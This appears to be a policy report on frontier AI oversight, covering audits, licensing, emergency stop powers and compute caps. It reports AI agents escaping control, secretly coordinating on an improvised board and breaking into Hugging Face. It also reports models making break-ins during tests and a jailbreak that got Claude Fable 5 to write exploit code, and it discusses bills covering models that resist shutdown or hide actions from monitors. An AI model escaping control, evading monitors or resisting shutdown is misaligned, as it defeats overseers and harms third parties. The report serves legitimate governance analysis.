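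Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office can still demand documents from Meta under the AI Act.

A European official who doubts a finding can therefore ask for the test results behind it, which a Californian official cannot routinely do. But the report is still due only when a model is released, so a company may never have to submit one for a model it uses only internally. The AI Office also needs staff who can tell a sound justification from one that is merely well written.

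### Audits and licensed verifiers

An audit reviews a company's safety decisions without depending on the company's own account. Illinois is the first US state to require one. A Michigan bill would impose a similar requirement but is not close to passing, according to CSIS. In October 2026, California Governor Newsom signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

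In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a national system in which the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess developers. Their first version was a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes checks every six months by auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. CAISI would have licensed the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

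The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, distinguishes between whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. Suppose a framework promises that two teams will test every model before staff can use it. A compliance auditor would look for records showing that two teams did so. A licensed verifier would also assess whether two teams are enough. The bill would require compliance audits of all large developers, but only the very largest would need the much harder review of adequacy.

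King explains that every six months, verifiers would send their conclusions to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. This would stop a company from negotiating milder conclusions before the government saw them. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, but could not itself stop the model.

The bill also needs a definition of adequacy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sounds reasonable, but it could allow a great deal. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 2 per cent chance that it will cause $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is

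0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion.

The benefits are ten times the expected loss, so the model passes, although many people would consider a one-in-fifty chance of such a disaster intolerable. The probability is also largely guesswork. Another verifier might put it at 25 per cent, calculate an expected loss of $25 billion and fail the model. Both verifiers could defend their estimates, because nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the probability, as an insurer would.

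Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the new version still relies on verification organizations and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such organizations, as part of a licensing system.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to having them whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Neither pledge is legally binding, so either company could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause.

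The main advantage of an embedded evaluator is being able to investigate problems as they arise. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents 69 days after the agents left their first message on the improvised board. An inspector who visited for one day every six months would have had a 38 per cent chance of arriving during that period, and one who visited for one day a year would have had a 19 per cent chance. Either could have found the messages later in old records, but by then the agents had broken into another company. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have asked questions in late May, when an internal team first saw agents reach the internet.

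Standing access would also make it harder for a company to control what a review covers, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills in Congress, partly because the other two leave testing to private organizations. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, evaluators would arrive in about July 2028, when the companies would probably have replaced their current models several times.

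Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see problems as the company sees them, or hope for a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits this risk by moving them after several years. An AI evaluator could also leak valuable secrets, carelessly or deliberately. Requiring government clearances and barring evaluators from joining the company for some years would reduce both risks but make recruitment harder.

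### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary version of outside review. On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
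- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design resembles how large companies oversee their accounts, and it covers training as well as release. But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the companies do not have to publish their audit results. A company could receive a damning report, do nothing and face no penalty. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could hire six auditors who each measure something different.

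The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards. That would help, but Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust problems, since competitors would be deciding together how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for following up the accord. Trump created this group of senior officials on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December the group agreed dates with the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by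 the end of January to review compliance.

Auditors will start work up to a month before companies have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check. If the auditors used that time to help write the standards, they would be auditing their own work.

The task force may recommend firmer measures. At its first meeting, in October, it discussed no new laws or rules but planned a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton later said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

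Scott Kupor, the Force's vice-chair, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance. He says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government will not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. The Force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, and its deadlines for the companies remain voluntary until then.

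### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of these plans let a developer choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose a client. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that tries to limit this problem. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that companies could pay them directly if the fee did not depend on the result. This would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but the company could still hire a different evaluator the following year.

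Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring them. The White House Accord has a committee of directors but nobody to inspect the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would have a licensing authority and would require GAO to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

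In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but doubts that its safeguards go far enough. He argues that without truly independent verification, oversight will begin too late.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests what could work better. Factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and those factories polluted less.

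Commerce could likewise assign verifiers at random and pay them from a levy on developers. Rechecking their work would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Even without rechecking, random assignment would remove the incentive to please the client at little cost.

### Finding enough qualified people

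Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. She adds that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays far more than universities can.

The careers of those who worked on the Carnegie study show how small the field is. By the time the study appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and another had moved to the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, who had been on the study's advisory group, had joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but a law that barred reviewers from any past or future tie to a developer might leave very few people to choose from.

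King is more optimistic and expects the recruits to include former engineers from AI companies, experts from safety institutes and veterans of the insurance industry. The number needed is also modest. If five leading developers each required a full-time team of 20, the country would need 100 reviewers, roughly the number of technical staff at UK AISI in 2025.

That calculation favours a single public team over several competing firms, each of which would need its own specialists in biology, hacking and machine learning. The Institute for Security and Technology argues similarly in its comments on OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes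 starting with government reviewers and handing over to approved private ones if a healthy market developed.

Money is the obvious obstacle. At an assumed $300,000 each, 100 specialists would cost $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget. Private verifiers would avoid this problem because developers would pay them, but a levy on developers could also fund a public team.

### Trade secrets and missing records

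Companies have good reasons to keep parts of their safety work secret. A detailed account of how a filter works can help someone defeat it, and test results can reveal an unreleased product to competitors. SB 53 therefore allows redactions, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The usual way to protect a company's secrets during a review is to show the reviewer everything and the public a redacted report, as the FRONTIER Act would. This works well if reviewers are trustworthy. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a security measure or an embarrassing result, so a law could also require the reviewer to confirm that each redaction is justified.

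Full access is of little use to reviewers if the company never recorded what happened. Germer wants records made at the time of a decision, because explanations written afterwards tend to make the decision look better. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only because it had kept the logs of old test runs. A duty to keep test logs and the minutes of release decisions for several years would be much simpler to write than a definition of adequate safety and would help every kind of reviewer.

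### Judging a company by its own promises

Financial auditors work from accounting rules that the company did not write, but under SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits, developers write most of the rules themselves. A company that promises to test every model for 30 days is in breach if it stops after 20, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" could stop after five days and probably pass. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to make vague ones, which is why Singer and colleagues want California to think carefully about how detailed frameworks should be.

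Defenders of this approach reply that governments do not yet know enough to write better rules, and that a fixed rule might stop a company from adopting an improved test. Even a modest published promise gives prosecutors something to enforce and lets critics embarrass the company that promises least. The FRONTIER Act would also limit vagueness by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.

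These are good arguments for letting companies choose their methods, but weaker ones for letting them choose how much danger the public should accept. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would leave much of that second choice to a private verifier, which has no better claim to make it than the companies do. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the safety standards that models must meet. Had it been in force, Anthropic could still have removed the pledge to pause from its own policy, but the government's standard would have continued to apply.

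## Licensing models and ordering them stopped

A reviewer who finds a model dangerous can warn the developer and the government, but somebody also needs the legal power to keep the model from running. Under licensing, the developer has to show that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas the government has to show that a model is dangerous to justify an emergency order.

### Who has to prove what

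When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a model's score falls within the margin of error, the model is held back under an approval system but keeps running under an emergency power to stop it.

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, of which one is dangerous. The authority's tests catch a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. In an average year the authority will block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two of every three models it blocks are safe. It could demand stronger evidence before blocking a model, but then it would let more dangerous models through.

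Licensing and emergency orders also work at different times. Under licensing, regulators decide whether to approve a model before outsiders get it, which is the only useful time to decide if the weights will be published. An emergency order can come later, or earlier if it covers training, but officials need evidence to justify one, and that evidence may be an accident that has already happened. Most licensing schemes therefore include some way to stop a model after approval.

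### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke those licences. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who led the subcommittee, included a licensing body in the framework they published that September. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind and told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

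The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, turned the idea into a model bill in April 2024. It would have created a new federal agency, required permits for the most powerful systems from the training stage onward, and given the agency emergency powers to halt dangerous systems. The milder Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would require developers to put their systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. It sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress later adopted the permanent rules that the department would have to propose.

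Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes back to full licensing. According to Hashim and colleagues, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's 2026 framework relies on charters, which normally give a company permission to operate, as a bank's charter does. Revoking a charter is so drastic that a regulator may hesitate to do it over one bad model.

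### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced a frontier model off the market without using a licensing law or an emergency power written for AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

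Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every laboratory's frontier models.

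Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called officials, and that the administration spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality on such short notice, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

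The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Anthropic replied that the technique gave no access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. It later tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and said all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

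Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of line with the findings. The government's best argument is that a small hole in a model's safeguards is more worrying when the model is stronger. That would justify urgent tests to see whether the hole could be widened, but it is a weaker argument for an immediate worldwide shutdown, especially as a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had known about the release in advance and had not objected.

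Concern about Chinese access may have been another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce often sends chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

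Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two authorities Commerce cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for exports that might end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor fit because the letter also covered uses unrelated to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant asking Fable about a spreadsheet.

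Using a model over the internet may not even count as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members think existing law doesn't cover it.

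Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can distil a model from its outputs, so access gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this doubtful. Export rules let an American company give foreign nationals in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model should not count as a controlled release just because its outputs could help someone copy the model.

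House members also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had relied on its own assessment of the risk and denied that a phone call had prompted the order.

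Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

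Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

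Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyses the letter that ended the controls. The letter records Anthropic's commitments in general terms and reserves the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change". It sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other developers cannot tell from the letter which jailbreaks would get their own models suspended.

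On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law whose process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

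By mid-July the government was deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House was approving releases. Constantin (2026) described the same shift of power away from the laboratories in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

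The scheme is formally voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out that the order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need a statute that the order does not invoke. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the order. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already concluded in June that the programme was an involuntary licensing regime.

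The framework that the White House completed in August is classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays leaked details from Axios: the reviews cover only closed models, and a developer's own employees can make only limited use of the model during the 30 days. If this is right, the framework goes further than the published order, which deals with sharing a model outside the company. The exemption for open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer cannot undo a mistake once it has published the weights. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still listed basic uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

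In early December Hashim and colleagues wrote that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The GPT-5.6 launch supports that description, since OpenAI changed it at the government's request and then waited for a signal. It is less certain that every major release since has needed the same signal, because the reviews are secret. A proper licensing law would give developers published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a way to appeal, none of which they can count on now.

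### Four ways to stop a model

The table compares the powers to order models stopped in three congressional proposals and a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. The FRONTIER Act column is based on section 8 of the July text.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
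| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has happened | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce proves the risk; the court also weighs the harm an order would do |
| Training | Covered | Not covered | Separate powers over development | Separate provisions on automated AI research |
| Internal use | Covered | Unclear | Testing before internal use | Separate provisions on containment failures |
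| Challenge | Hearing at Commerce; courts only after a final order | Appeal to the same secretary within 48 hours | Open while the sponsors draft | The court decides without deferring to Commerce |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. This would need only a preliminary basis, but the secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a full finding, last up to 90 days and be renewable. The secretary would have to give written reasons, say what the developer must change, and lift the order once the risk has gone.

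The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of the ways the bill lists, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The bill takes this definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, which uses it to determine what companies have to write about, and would also use it to determine when the government may stop them.

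The Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar for ordering a model stopped, but an order could come only after an incident. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or escaping control, as well as unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage. The secretary would have to check that the company had obeyed the order. An appeal would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date.

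Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm the public might suffer without an order. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

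Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved after losing its best model for 18 days because of a secret letter. But courts can grant urgent orders quickly when a statute requires it, so the draft could have kept the judge and still required a decision within days.

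### The July breach as a test case

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the worst of it. A power to order models stopped could not have ended the attack while it was going on, because nobody in government knew whom to order. From 20 July, an order could have frozen the research model's training and use until OpenAI understood what had gone wrong. An order might have prevented the attack if OpenAI had been obliged to report in late May, when a team first saw agents reach the internet.

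**The FRONTIER Act** would probably have allowed a provisional order. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded control, both of which are on the bill's list, and orders under the bill can cover training and internal use. The damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so the secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something much worse. That argument could support a 45-day order while officials investigated. A final order would have been harder to justify once OpenAI had contained the agents.

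It is doubtful whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied to this incident. The bill covers a model's escape from control regardless of the damage, but it excludes incidents during structured testing, which is when this one started. Even if the secretary overcame that objection, the order could not have affected the model's training.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to preventing such a breach, because government evaluators would test a model before staff used it. They would have seen this model in time only if a hacking test on a half-trained model counts as internal use. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the act passed, and that power would probably have applied here if the final text covers models still in training.

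**Anthropic's draft** might have applied through its provisions on containment failures. Commerce would have needed detailed evidence to win an ordinary petition, and OpenAI held most of it. OpenAI did not publish its full account until 26 August.

A licence for release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not have covered this internal research model. Export controls would not have helped either, because barring foreign employees from the model would not have made its agents any less likely to escape.

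The result is nearly the opposite in the Fable case. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would probably have refused to suspend a model over a flaw that weaker models shared. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary might have obtained a provisional order that lasted longer than the actual suspension, though the order would have come with written reasons and Anthropic would usually have had a chance to fix the flaw first.

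### Penalties and the European powers

Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day per violation, and anyone who did so knowingly and deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. The Kill Switch Act would set penalties of $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for lacking the means to shut a model down.

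For a company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one violation is a tenth of its income. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day is one per cent. A company might pay that if a launch were valuable enough, though the penalty could be higher. State penalties are smaller. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, and New York's act allows up to $3 million for a repeated one. But deliberate violations of export-control law are crimes, and the risk of prison for executives helps to explain why Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours.

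The European Union's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be about $1.1 billion for the same company. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach that sum in 110 days. But before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the developer's reply, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can also begin with a "structured dialogue" and accept binding commitments instead of ordering changes. Such an agreement would resemble the deal that ended the Fable suspension, but would be made within a legal framework.

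These powers have applied only since August 2026, and four months is too short to resolve a contested case, so there is little record to judge them by. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The larger gap is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a dangerous product from Europe, but it would have struggled to halt the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

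### The danger of political misuse

Critics of both licensing and emergency orders fear that a president would use these powers against companies he dislikes, and the government's treatment of Anthropic is good evidence for that fear. In February and March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of AI, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the administrative record for those actions as "slim".

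That case is separate from the Fable order, and Sacks denied any link between them. Still, a power to approve models could do more damage than a single punishment, because a company would need the government's consent for each new product. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could use this leverage to extract concessions, including over what models may say. The Center for American Progress, on the opposite side politically, imagines the government giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

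Supporters of a statute can reply that all of this happened, or could happen, without one. A law that required published findings, fixed criteria and court review would make abuse harder than it is today. This reply is strong, but it depends on the details of the law. The FRONTIER Act would bar court review during a provisional order, so a hostile secretary could take a company's main product off the market for 45 days before a judge heard the case. Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the first action against Anthropic. Congress could let an order take effect at once and still require a court to review it within, say, seven days.

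### Capture, delay and the standard of evidence

Licensing may protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and months of testing, and their staff would probably help write the criteria. High thresholds exempt most small companies, at least at first. An emergency power is better in this respect because it costs a company nothing until the government uses it, but a company can still use it against a rival. Several companies lobbied officials before the Fable order. Amazon's motives are especially hard to judge because it had invested billions in the company it reported. A law could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring officials to disclose who supplied the evidence.

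Approval also takes time. If a developer replaces its flagship model every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of the model's time at the frontier. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Much of a review can run alongside the company's own tests, which shortens the delay. A deadline like the one OpenAI proposes for CAISI's evaluations would limit the remaining delay, but it could let models through before their testing is finished.

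Other critics think the proposed emergency powers would be too hard to use. Suppose suspending a model for 45 days would cost $1 billion and prevent a possible disaster costing $50 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster during that time is above

$1 billion / $50 billion = 2 per cent.

At a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is $5 billion, five times the $1 billion cost of the suspension. Yet a court might well refuse to call a 10 per cent risk "imminent", and Anthropic's draft includes an explicit instruction for the judge to consider the cost of the suspension but none to consider the expected loss.

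A low standard of evidence also has drawbacks, as Fable's users found. The FRONTIER Act's two stages are a sensible compromise, because weak evidence can justify a short pause but a longer one requires a proper finding. The Act's definition of catastrophe is less suitable. If an agent breaks into dozens of servers without anyone's permission, its developer cannot control it, and officials should be able to order the developer to find out why without first having to predict a billion dollars of damage.

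## Capping the size of training runs

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

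No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk launched xAI in July. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4. The letter also gave no way to tell, before training ended, whether a new system would be more powerful than GPT-4.

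In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a second, much more demanding statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It set no numerical limit either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a prohibition could work. Its draft agreement would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence.

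### The proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for enforcing international limits on AI and found numerical thresholds in four. The four are MIRI's draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors; and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

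| Proposal | Forbidden training | Training allowed under supervision | Limits on the speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Monitored sites only above 16 H100 chips (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP, given as an example | None stated | No fixed limit |
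| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, forbidden above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, forbidden above 10^20 |

The original works present two of these figures differently. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a strict cap, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the later one may state what was meant in the earlier one. The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human* applies to running a model, not to training one.

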